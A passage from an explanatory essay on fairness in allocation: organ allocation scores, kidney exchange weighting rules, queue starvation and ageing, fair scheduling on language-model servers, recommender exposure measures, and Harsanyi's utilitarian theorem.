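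Neither model looked obviously wrong by itself, which may be why the problem went unnoticed. One could find it by changing one fact about a patient and recalculating the score, or by simulating a waiting list. A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay cites a letter in *The Lancet* that partly defends the low priority. The letter apparently argues that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify a lower score for some of them, but it doesn't explain why a model should predict that cancer makes somebody live longer.

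NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models on 4 October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. Both changes left the five-year cap in place. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 change had worked as intended for patients with cancer.

### Did fewer people die?

The strongest argument for the scheme is that deaths on the waiting list fell. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared registry data from before and after the change. In the first two years, waiting-list mortality was significantly lower ($p<0.0001$), and patients lived longer after joining the list ($p=0.005$). Survival after transplants did not worsen. About 68% of livers from brain-dead donors were allocated using the score in that period.

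The later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the yearly groups since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, so at least one group did no better than patients under the old system, although the pandemic disrupted part of the period.

It's also unclear how much of the early improvement came from predicting benefit. The UK introduced the score and a national list together, so livers could now reach very sick patients in regions that had been short of them. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this, or a better measure of need, saved the lives. If they are right, the UK might have had much the same improvement from a national list with a smaller age effect.

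However, death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups as livers moved from younger to older patients, according to the *Lancet Healthy Longevity* study. Someone who thinks everyone waiting should face the same risk of death could see this as correcting an unfairness. Most of the patients who lost priority are still alive on the list, but death rates don't reflect the years they spend too ill to work or start a family.

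### The review

NHS Blood and Transplant held a formal review of the scheme and shared draft recommendations with patients in September 2025. As PSC Support describes the draft, it recommended:

- a score based on need, with measures of quality of life as well as the risk of death;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- an appeals process;
- a calculator with which people could work out a patient's priority;
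- extra points for some diagnoses that the main score handles badly.

A score based on need would not necessarily help the 30-year-old in the example. If need means the risk of dying soon without a transplant, the 65-year-old still comes first, because they have one year to live and the 30-year-old has three. If need means severity on blood tests, two equally ill patients tie whatever their ages. Ranking by risk of death could also leave people with a slow but miserable disease near the bottom, which is why PSC Support wants quality of life and extra points included from the start.

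In November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), statisticians were examining the recommendations' likely effects. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, then announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The new scheme was therefore only entering implementation at the start of 2026, and Manas gave no date for replacing the score. PSC Support says that some smaller changes to the scheme had waited more than five years after committees agreed to them.

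A simple priority order can have similar effects without a statistical model. Until December 2026, the UK placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times longer than adults. After pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December that children would get much higher priority from the following week.

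### How kidney exchange works

A liver scheme ranks patients for one organ at a time. Kidney exchange has to choose many transplants together, because each living donor will give a kidney only if their own patient receives one. Whether a patient gets a kidney can therefore depend on whom their donor is able to help.

A programme can represent the pool as a diagram with a point for each patient-donor pair. It draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor is compatible with the second pair's patient. A loop of arrows is called a cycle, and every patient in it receives a kidney from the previous pair's donor. Surgeons do all the transplants in a cycle at once, because a donor could otherwise back out after their own patient had received a kidney. This limits most programmes to cycles of two, three or four pairs.

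A chain begins with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The recipient's own donor then gives a kidney to another patient, and so on. If somebody backs out, the chain stops, but no patient's donor has given a kidney before that patient received one. The operations can therefore take place on different days, and chains can be much longer than cycles.

Each possible cycle or chain $c$ has a weight $w_c$, the sum of the weights of its transplants. The programme solves

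$$\max \sum_c w_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \le 1 \text{ for every pair } v,$$

where $x_c$ is 1 if the programme chooses $c$ and 0 if not. The constraint stops it from using any pair twice. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the solution is the plan with the most transplants.

This objective tends to pass over highly sensitised patients, whose antibodies would react against most donors' kidneys. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, say that these patients' median wait in the United States is about three times as long as that of less sensitised patients. Because few donors can give to them, they appear in few possible cycles and chains, and a larger exchange that needs one of the same donors can easily displace them.

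### Extra weight for sensitised patients

In 2014 John Dickerson and colleagues proposed multiplying the weight of each transplant for a highly sensitised patient by $1+\gamma$, where policymakers choose $\gamma$. Suppose only patient 1 in the earlier four-patient example is highly sensitised. The swap between patients 1 and 2 now scores $2+\gamma$, and the three-way exchange among patients 2, 3 and 4 still scores 3.

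With $\gamma = 0.5$, patient 1 has no chance, as before. With $\gamma = 1.5$, patient 1 is certain to be in the chosen plan, but patients 3 and 4 have no chance and the number of planned transplants falls from three to two. Changing the multiplier changes who has no chance, just as raising patient 5's weight did in the hospital example.

The loss can be larger than one transplant in three. Suppose an altruistic donor could either give to a highly sensitised patient whose own donor matches nobody, or start a chain of transplants to ten less sensitised patients. With $\gamma = 10$, the single transplant scores 11 and the chain scores 10, so the programme chooses one transplant over ten. McElfresh and Dickerson prove that when chains can be any length, the loss can reach a fraction $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ of the largest possible total, which is half for $\gamma=1$ and 80% for $\gamma=4$.

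Such cases may be rare in large pools with many compatible donors. In a standard mathematical model of random pools, giving priority to sensitised patients reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%, and doesn't reduce it at all if there is more than one altruistic donor for every eight pairs. Real pools have fewer possible matches than those in the model, so the reduction can be much larger.

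Dickerson and colleagues had also proposed setting a minimum number of transplants for the sensitised group. Their second rule picks the plan with the highest total from those that give these patients at least a share $\alpha$ of the most transplants they could get as a group. It protects the group more reliably than a multiplier does, but in the worst case it too can lose nearly all the transplants.

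McElfresh and Dickerson therefore designed a hybrid rule that limits the loss. Let $u_H$ be the number of transplants for highly sensitised patients and $u_L$ the number for the others. Policymakers choose a threshold $\Delta$, and each plan gets the score

$$
\begin{cases}
u_L + u_H - \Delta & \text{if } u_L - u_H > \Delta,\\
2u_H & \text{if } |u_L-u_H| \le \Delta,\\
u_L+u_H+\Delta & \text{if } u_H-u_L>\Delta.
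\end{cases}
$$

Suppose $\Delta = 2$, and the largest plan treats six less sensitised patients and one highly sensitised patient, for a score of $7-2=5$. A plan that treats three of each scores 6, so the rule selects it, giving one fewer transplant overall but treating two more highly sensitised patients. If the only alternative were a plan that treats two of each, which scores 4, the rule would select the largest plan, because the alternative would give three fewer transplants to treat one more highly sensitised patient.

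With two groups, the hybrid rule's total is never more than $2\Delta$ below the largest possible total. McElfresh and Dickerson compared it with the other two rules on 314 real pools from a national US exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing. They set $\Delta$ to 10% of the largest total, which limits the loss to 20%, and varied the probability that a planned transplant would go ahead.

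The hybrid rule kept the loss within its limit, but when planned transplants often failed, it gave highly sensitised patients nothing in some pools. The minimum-share rule always gave these patients something where possible, but its largest losses grew as transplants became less reliable. The multiplier guaranteed neither a limit on the loss nor a minimum for the group. So policymakers can use these rules to limit the loss from fairness or to guarantee sensitised patients a share, but they can't do both in every pool.

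None of the three rules guarantees anything to a particular patient. Sensitised patients as a group can get more transplants while the hardest to match among them still get none. Protecting each patient would need a different method, such as a lottery over exchange plans.

### When planned transplants fail

McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson (2018) report in *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* that, in many cases, more than half of planned transplants do not go ahead, for example because a patient becomes too ill or a final test finds an incompatibility. A patient in the plan therefore often has less than a 50% chance of receiving a kidney.

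In one example, an altruistic donor could start a chain that reaches all five patients in a small pool. Two separate swaps could instead give kidneys to four of them, leaving one out. A programme that maximises planned transplants chooses the chain. But if the first transplant in the chain fails, nobody gets a kidney, whereas if one of the swaps fails, the other still gives two patients kidneys.

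Suppose each transplant has an independent 50% chance of going ahead, and a swap goes ahead only if both of its transplants are possible. The chain then produces 0.97 transplants on average and the swaps produce 1.00. These totals are almost the same, but patient 3 has a 12.5% chance of a transplant with the chain and no chance with the swaps. A programme that allows for failures may be more reliable overall and still exclude someone a simpler programme would have included.

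McElfresh and colleagues also note that better medical data can't remove all the uncertainty in the weights, because some of it comes from disagreement among policymakers. Some would favour younger patients and others the sickest. The committee has to combine their views into one number for each transplant, and no measurement could show whether that number is right.

### Asking the public for weights

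In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried getting the weights from members of the public. They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age was the most popular answer, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, and general health came next.

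The researchers then made up eight patients who differed in these three ways. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people each chose who should get a single kidney in all 28 possible pairs, which produced 8,092 choices.

To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each patient $i$ a positive score $s_i$ and assumes that people choose patient $i$ over patient $j$ with probability

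$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

They set the top patient's score to 1. They also made a second set of weights with the same order but tiny, equal gaps.

| Patient | How often people chose them | Survey weight | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
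| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The survey asked people which of two patients should get a single kidney, so it didn't show whether they would save one favoured patient instead of two others. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their program found the plans with the most transplants, then chose the one with the highest total weight.

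They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with a 50% chance that each planned match would go ahead. Without the weights, the program matched about 62% of pairs whatever the patient's profile. The weights left the overall rate unchanged, but patients with the three profiles at the top of the table got kidneys substantially more often, and patients with the bottom three got them substantially less often. Patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

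No profile's rate fell to zero, because a patient who loses a tie stays in the pool and may win a later one. But these rates are group averages, so some individuals could still have had no chance.

The weights made a large difference to pairs who were already hard to match because of their blood types, and almost none to other pairs. A patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB blood can give only to a type AB patient. The public's preferences therefore had little effect on the chances of a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but could greatly reduce the chances of one with type O blood.

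The match rates hardly changed when the researchers replaced the survey weights with the evenly spaced ones, or with other weights that kept the same order. The hospital example would lead us to expect this if most ties are between plans that differ by one patient.

The size of the gaps between weights can matter when plans differ by more than one patient. Suppose the program can treat either the top and bottom patients in the table or the second and third. The first plan scores higher with the survey weights (1.003 to 0.339), but the second scores higher with the evenly spaced weights (1.997 to 1.993). Such choices seem to have been too rare in the simulations to affect the results much.

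Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and doctors to help set the weights, with expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Their results suggest that, where weights only break ties, the people setting them should spend most of their time deciding who ranks above whom.

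## How do schedulers and recommender systems leave some people waiting or unseen?

A patient who isn't matched in one run of a kidney exchange can stay in the pool for the next. Similarly, a clinic or a shared computer may turn nobody away and only decide who goes first. But a rule that minimises the total cost of waiting can make some people wait many times longer than others, and if the queue is busy enough, they are never served. A recommender system may likewise never show some songs, articles or job adverts to anyone.

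### Why the cheapest queue has strict priorities

Suppose a server deals with customers one at a time. Each minute that customer $i$ waits costs $c_i$, and serving them takes $m_i$ minutes. If A and B are both waiting, serving A first costs $c_B m_A$, because B has to wait while the server deals with A. Serving B first costs $c_A m_B$. So A should go first if

$$\frac{c_A}{m_A} > \frac{c_B}{m_B}.$$

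If $\mu = 1/m$ is the rate at which the server serves a type of customer, the rule is to serve whoever has the highest $c\mu$. Operations researchers call this the c-mu rule. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) credits Smith, and Cox and Smith, with first observing that it minimises waiting costs exactly.

Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014), a set of teaching slides, gives an example with two types of customer. Waiting costs $3 a minute for the first type and $5 for the second, but the server can handle ten of the first type per minute and five of the second. Multiplying cost by service rate gives 30 for the first type and 25 for the second, so the first type always goes first, and would do so however small the difference, as with the hospital's weights.

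This is the same corner result as in the hospital example. Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran (2018) explain in *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* that with two classes of customer, every achievable pair of average waits lies on a line segment. The ends of the segment correspond to the corners, and are reached by giving one class or the other strict priority.

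### A queue with two classes

How much longer the low-priority class waits depends on how busy the server is. Let $\rho_H$ and $\rho_L$ be the fractions of the server's time that the high and low classes need. Customers arrive at random, and the server finishes with one customer before starting on another. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the average waits:

$$W_H = \frac{R}{1-\rho_H}, \qquad W_L = \frac{R}{(1-\rho_H)(1-\rho_H-\rho_L)}.$$

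Here $R$ is the average time a new arrival waits for the server to finish its current customer, counting zero if the server is idle. Under first come, first served, everybody would wait $R/(1-\rho_H-\rho_L)$ on average. Low-class customers wait this figure divided by $1-\rho_H$ on average, because high-class customers who arrive later go ahead of them.

Suppose the high class needs 90% of the server's time and the low class 5%. If service times follow an exponential distribution, $R$ is 0.95 of an average service time. The waits, measured in average service times, are

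$$W_H = \frac{0.95}{0.10} = 9.5, \qquad W_L = \frac{0.95}{0.10 \times 0.05} = 190.$$

Under first come, first served, both classes would wait 19.

A manager who tracks only the average wait would not notice the change. High-class customers make up 18 of every 19 arrivals, so the average under strict priority is $(18 \times 9.5 + 190)/19 = 19$, the same as before. Virtamo proves a general version of this, known as Kleinrock's conservation theorem. If all classes have the same average service time, a reordering that ignores how long individual jobs will take can move waiting from one class to another but cannot change the average wait.

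The saving from strict priority can be tiny. If a minute's wait costs 1.01 for the high class and 1.00 for the low class, strict priority reduces the total cost by about 0.5% compared with first come, first served, but makes the low class wait ten times as long. If the low class's cost then rose to 1.02, the priority order would reverse, and the low class would wait 1 service time on average and the high class 20.

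The low class waits much longer as the server gets busier. If high-class work rises from 90% to 94% of capacity, the low class's average wait rises from 190 to 1,650 service times. Once the two classes together need more than 100% of capacity, the low-class queue grows without limit. If high-class work alone exceeds capacity, the server eventually stops serving the low class at all, which computer scientists call starvation. This is a case of exclusion, because the server could take a low-class customer at any moment.

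### Letting priority rise with waiting

The standard remedy is ageing, which raises a customer's priority as they wait. In a version that Gupta and colleagues trace to Leonard Kleinrock, a customer who arrived at time $\tau$ has priority $b(t-\tau)$ at time $t$, and $b$ is larger for the high class. If the low class's $b$ is half as large, a low-class customer who has waited 40 minutes has the same priority as a high-class customer who has waited 20.

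With $r$ for the ratio of the low class's $b$ to the high class's, the low class's average wait in the example is

$$W_L = \frac{19}{1-0.9(1-r)}.$$

The low class waits 190 when $r=0$, which is strict priority, and 19 when $r=1$, which is first come, first served. When $r=0.5$, the low class waits about 34.5 and the high class waits 18.1.

A lottery can produce almost the same result. Gupta and colleagues describe a rule that picks the next customer at random, giving some classes more weight than others. If each high-class customer in the queue holds two tickets and each low-class customer holds one, their formula gives average waits of 18.2 for the high class and 33.9 for the low class.

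| Rule | High class's wait | Low class's wait |
|---|---|---|
| High class always first | 9.5 | 190 |
| Low class ages at a tenth of the rate | 14.5 | 100 |
| Low class ages at half the rate | 18.1 | 34.5 |
| Lottery, two tickets to one | 18.2 | 33.9 |
| First come, first served | 19 | 19 |
| Low class always first | 20 | 1 |

The average over all customers is 19 in every row. Gupta and colleagues prove that, among rules that never leave the server idle, interrupt a customer or use advance knowledge of service times, only first come, first served minimises the longest class average. A manager who thinks the high class deserves some priority can choose a row above first come, first served. With costs of 1.01 and 1.00, ageing at half the rate gives a cost only about 0.4% higher than strict priority does.

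Ageing, which raises customers' priority as they wait, has to be fast enough to work. If high-class work exceeds capacity for a long time, high-class customers also wait longer and longer, and a low-class customer whose priority rises too slowly never catches up with them.

Most operating systems use a cruder method. Arpaci-Dusseau's *Scheduling* (2023), a textbook chapter, describes a design that versions of Unix and Windows have used, in which programs move between queues of different priority. A program that uses a lot of processor time drops to the lowest-priority queue, where it would get no processor time if enough short, interactive programs kept arriving. To prevent this, the system periodically moves every program back to the highest-priority queue. Solaris, a version of Unix, does this about once a second by default.

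The interval is hard to choose. If it is too long, long-running programs may starve, and if it is too short, interactive programs may not get their proper share. The chapter borrows the computer scientist John Ousterhout's phrase "voo-doo constants" for settings like this, which seem to need black magic to get right.

Priorities also give people a reason to exploit the rule. In an early version of the same design, a program kept its high priority if it gave up the processor just before its time ran out. A programmer could use this to take nearly all the processor's time, leaving little for programs in the lower queues.

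### Lotteries for processor time

Waldspurger and Weihl (1994), in *Lottery Scheduling*, proposed dividing a processor's time by lottery. Each program holds some tickets, and the system draws a ticket to decide which program runs next. A program with $t$ of the $T$ tickets has a $t/T$ chance of winning each draw, so every program with a ticket has some chance of running. Their prototype had about as much overhead as the standard scheduler it replaced.

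A lottery scheduler can strongly favour some programs without excluding the others by giving the favoured ones more tickets. Waldspurger (1995), in *Lottery and Stride Scheduling*, suggests imitating strict priorities by giving each priority level 100 times as many tickets as the one below. With one program on each of two levels, the lower one would still run about once in every 101 turns.

A small chance can still mean a long wait. Waldspurger simulated a million draws between two programs, one with 13 tickets and the other with one. The program with one ticket won about once in 14 draws, as expected, but its longest wait was 135 draws. More tickets would shorten its waits, but a long wait would remain possible unless it held every ticket.

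Waldspurger's second method, stride scheduling, gives programs the same shares without randomness. Each program has a running total, and the system always runs the program with the lowest total. In the 13-to-1 case, the large program's total rises by 1 each time it runs and the small program's by 13. The small program therefore runs exactly once in every 14 turns.

This works because a processor's time comes in thousands of small, nearly identical slices, so programs can take turns and each gets almost exactly its share over a minute. A hospital with one liver can't give a patient one-fourteenth of it, and promising the fourteenth liver doesn't help a patient who will die before it arrives. When people need a good once and soon, the closest substitute for a share is a chance of getting it.

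### Patients in overbooked appointments

Clinics use similar mathematics to schedule patients. Because some patients miss their appointments, a clinic may book two people into the same slot. If both arrive, one has to wait. Two patients who each have a 50% chance of attending will both arrive 25% of the time, compared with 81% for two patients who each have a 90% chance. A scheduler designed to keep waiting and overtime low will therefore double-book the patients it predicts will be absent.

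*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) examined appointment scheduling using data from a large specialty clinic whose black patients had a higher predicted risk of not attending. The usual scheduling objective is a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time. The paper found that state-of-the-art scheduling with this objective made black patients in the data wait about 30% longer than other patients.

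A patient who always attends can get a bad slot because the model groups them with people who don't. Harris points out in an INFORMS press release, *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), that black patients may miss appointments because of problems outside their control, such as transport. The release also reports 30% longer waits at "doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities", although the study's evidence comes from one clinic.

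Samorani and colleagues then changed the objective to minimise the waiting time of the racial group with the longest expected wait. This removed the difference between the groups, and the schedule performed about as well overall. Methods that did not use race failed to achieve both aims. As with the rules for sensitised kidney patients, equal group averages don't guarantee anything to a particular person. The new objective could still repeatedly give a reliable patient bad slots, as long as others in the same group had better ones.

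### Queues for language models

Starvation has reappeared in the servers that run large language models, where many clients share the same processors. Even if a server has no priorities and takes requests in order of arrival, one client can send enough requests to fill the queue and leave everyone else waiting.

In *Token Latency Fairness*, Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, with one heavy client and one light client. With their own scheduler, the light client waited 3.2 seconds for the first token (a small piece of text) of a reply. With plain SGLang, it waited 66 times as long, or about three and a half minutes.

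An earlier remedy, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a count of the tokens it has processed for each client and favours the client with the lowest count. It's a close relative of stride scheduling. *Equinox* (2025) explains that this prevents starvation without wasting capacity, as a fixed limit on each client's requests per minute would. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) states the guarantee that such a scheduler should meet. If clients $f$ and $g$ both always have requests waiting, the amounts of service they receive must satisfy

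$$|W_f - W_g| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a constant that doesn't grow with time.

One difficulty is deciding what to count. According to *Equinox*, two clients with the same number of tokens can use very different amounts of computing, for example if one sends many short requests and the other sends a few long ones.

Two clients can receive equal service over an hour even if one of them waits several minutes for one reply. In Bali and colleagues' test, the light client still waited 28 times as long with the Virtual Token Counter as with their own scheduler.

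Bali and colleagues instead guarantee each client a maximum delay. If a client would have received a token after $d$ seconds with a fair share of the machine to itself, it must receive that token within $d+\delta$ seconds on the shared machine. The scheduler sets a deadline for every token accordingly. Setting $\delta$ to zero would amount to giving each client a separate part of the machine, which leaves capacity idle when some clients send few requests. A larger $\delta$ allows more sharing. The guarantee covers only clients who stay within their fair share, so a client who exceeds it may still wait a long time.

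### Items that nobody sees

Recommender systems allocate people's attention. A music service might predict how likely each listener is to play each song, then show each listener the ten songs with the highest predictions for that listener. If the tenth song has a prediction of 5.00% and the eleventh has 4.99%, the list leaves out the eleventh.

Different listeners get different lists, so a song that only a few people love can still appear. But if each list has ten songs, the service would never show a song that is everyone's eleventh choice, even if that song had a higher average prediction than most of the songs that do appear.

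Missing one list matters more because a service learns about a song mainly from how people respond when it shows them the song. Suppose two new songs compete for one slot, and that listeners would play the first 5.0% of the time and the second 5.2%. The service does not know these rates, so it starts by showing each song to 200 listeners. Eleven play the first song and nine play the second, which gives estimates of 5.5% and 4.5%. The second song was a little unlucky, but it would get nine or fewer plays in about 40% of such trials.

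The service now shows the first song to the next 10,000 listeners, because it has the higher estimate. About 500 of them play it, and its estimate falls to about 5.0%. The second song's estimate is still 4.5%, because no one else has seen it. The service therefore keeps showing the first song, and can do so indefinitely, even though the second is slightly better.

If the second song had instead, by luck, got 15 plays out of 200, the service would have shown it to many more people and its estimate would have fallen from 7.5% towards 5.2%. So a service that always shows the song with the highest estimate corrects its overestimates but tends to keep its underestimates.

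If the service showed the second song to a random 1% of 10,000 listeners, 100 would see it and about five would play it. It would take nearly 100,000 showings of each song to distinguish play rates of 5.0% and 5.2% with reasonable confidence. A little random exposure can therefore correct a bad underestimate of a song, but it can't reliably rank two nearly equal songs. Ranking them wrongly makes almost no difference to listeners, but it deprives the second musician of the whole audience.

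Real services can also predict who will like a song from its style or from the tastes of people who found it through a search or a friend. This weakens the loop, although it may help little if the song is unusual or its maker has no following. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that a system may recommend interesting work by new creators less often than equally or less interesting work by popular ones, and may not recommend some items at all.

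### Which measures reveal the zeros?

The simplest measure of an item's exposure is the number of users whose list includes it, which we can call $E_i$. Coverage is the share of items in the catalogue with $E_i > 0$. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, describes how unevenly the exposure is spread. If we number the $n$ items from least to most exposed,

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j-n-1)\,E_j}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n} E_j}.$$

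The index is 0 if every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 if one item in a large catalogue gets all of it.

Rampisela examines these and several other measures. Some of them don't show whether a system has left an item out. Suppose a service has four songs and shows two of them to each of its six listeners. The first recommender never shows one of the songs and shows each of the others to four listeners. The second shows one song to all six listeners and each of the others to two.

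| Measure | Exposures 0, 4, 4, 4 | Exposures 2, 2, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 75% | 100% |
| Gini index (lower is more equal) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Jain's index (higher is more equal) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of songs with at least an equal share | 75% | 25% |
| Lowest exposure | 0 | 2 |

The Gini index is the same for both recommenders. So is Jain's index, a measure from computer networking that divides the square of the total exposure by $n$ times the sum of the squared exposures. The fourth measure counts the songs that get at least three of the 12 showings, which is an equal share. The first recommender looks much fairer by this measure, although it is the only one that leaves a song with no listeners.

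Coverage shows whether any items went unseen, but it counts an item that one person saw the same as an item that a million people saw. Evaluations would also need to report the lowest exposures or, better still, the whole distribution.

Another measure, based on entropy, adds up $p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is item $i$'s share of all showings. As written, the formula is undefined if any item has no exposure, because zero has no logarithm. Rampisela describes this situation as common in practice. The usual fix is to count such items as contributing zero, which makes the formula work but makes the excluded items easy to overlook.

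The equal-share measure fails when there are more items than total places on people's recommendation lists, as in some very large music and location datasets. The equal share then rounds down to zero, so every item meets it, and a recommender that showed everyone the same ten songs would get a perfect score.

With so few places, some items must miss out in any one round, so one would have to look at many rounds to tell whether each item has some chance of appearing.

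Position matters too, because people are less likely to look at items further down a list. One common formula multiplies an item's exposure by $\gamma^{z-1}$, where $z$ is its position and $\gamma$ is the probability that a user goes on to the next item. With $\gamma = 0.8$, an item in tenth place gets about 13% of the exposure it would get in first place. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it gets 0.2%, so a song that is always tenth would count towards coverage but have almost no audience.

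Measuring exposure for each creator is also useful, because any claim to an audience would belong to the creator rather than the song. A musician with one popular song and nine that get no exposure is in a much better position than a musician whose only song gets none.

### What would a guaranteed minimum cost?

A service can avoid zeros by requiring every item to appear on some minimum number of lists. The cost depends on how many places the requirement moves and how much less people like the items that fill them:

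$$\text{loss} = \text{share of places moved} \times \text{relative drop in response}.$$

Suppose a service recommends ten songs to each of its 1,000 listeners, filling 10,000 places, and 300 of its 500 songs currently get none. Guaranteeing each song two places would reassign 600 places, or 6% of the total. If listeners would play the newly included songs 4.5% of the time and the songs they replace 5.0%, plays from those places would fall by a tenth, and the service would lose 0.6% of its total plays.

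If listeners would play the unseen songs only 1% of the time, the same guarantee would cause a loss of 4.8%. Raising the minimum to an equal share of 20 places per song would move at least 60% of the places. The loss would then be at least 6% if the songs were nearly equal in appeal, and at least 48% if listeners played the unseen songs only 1% of the time. The loss therefore grows with the size of the guarantee and with how much less listeners like the songs it protects.

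The service can lose less relevance by showing each song to the listeners most likely to enjoy it. Rampisela proposes judging a recommender by its distance from the Pareto frontier, the set of results where one can't increase fairness without making the recommendations less relevant. A recommender short of this frontier could improve both, so its current results may make fairness seem to require a greater loss of relevance than it does.

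A service could technically meet the guarantee by putting songs in tenth place on the lists of people who never scroll that far. A minimum for each song would also reward a musician who uploaded the same song 100 times, which is another reason to set the minimum for each creator.

### When people aren't interested

Some items may get little exposure because few people want them. Rampisela distinguishes between fairness that requires equal exposure for every item and fairness that requires exposure to depend on something such as relevance. Under the second, a song that nobody enjoys may deserve very little exposure. The Gini index and coverage don't measure relevance, so a service scores worse on both for leaving out a song that its listeners would hate.

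The reply is convincing for a song that many suitable listeners have already skipped. It is much weaker for a song whose low score is mostly a guess, because the service's own choices may be why nobody has played it. We can't tell from a high Gini index which kind of song is being left out.

A limited trial can often separate the two. Suppose a service shows a new song to 500 people who like similar music. Songs on their lists usually get played 5% of the time, so an equally appealing song would get about 25 plays. If only five people play the new song, it is very unlikely to be as appealing as the others, and the service has a good reason to stop showing it. If 22 people play it, the song could easily be just as appealing, and a service that drops it for falling three plays short is acting on a difference it can't distinguish from chance.

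## Is it unfair to give someone no chance when the total is the same?

The patient with a weight of 0.99 did not get the organ because the other patient would benefit slightly more. If both patients had a weight of 1.00, that reason would no longer apply, and a coin toss would produce the same total as giving the organ to either of them.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this to criticise a theorem by John Harsanyi, one of the best-known arguments for judging policies by a weighted sum. Diamond thought the coin toss was better and concluded that one of the theorem's assumptions had to be wrong.

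| Policy | Heads | Tails | Person 1's chance | Person 2's chance | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the good to person 1 | Person 1 gets it | Person 1 gets it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Person 1 gets it | Person 2 gets it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the coin toss, in Diamond's phrase, gives person 2 a "fair shake".

The judgement that it is unfair to give someone no chance is much older than the economics. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote the judge at his trial, who thought the crew should have drawn lots. The judge reasoned that lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guard against "partiality and oppression". Diamond gives only the first reason. If the second were the only reason, an official whom everybody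 knew to be impartial could skip the draw.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries fit expected utility theory. That is, we can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average, weighting each number by its probability.
- Society's ranking of lotteries also fits expected utility theory.
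- The Pareto condition holds. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

It follows that society ranks every lottery $p$ by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities,

$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b,$$

where the weights $a_i$ are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, think this may well be the greatest advance in twentieth-century ethics. They explain the proof with an example involving two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set their utilities for a banana at 1 and for a coconut at 0. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.3. How good is it for society if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry?

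Consider two ways of using a coin. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. They are both indifferent, so by the Pareto condition society is too. If $W(0,0)=0$, expected utility theory then gives

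$$\tfrac12 W(0.6,\,0.3) = \tfrac12 W(0.6,\,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,\,0.3).$$

So the value of the two gifts together is the sum of their separate values.

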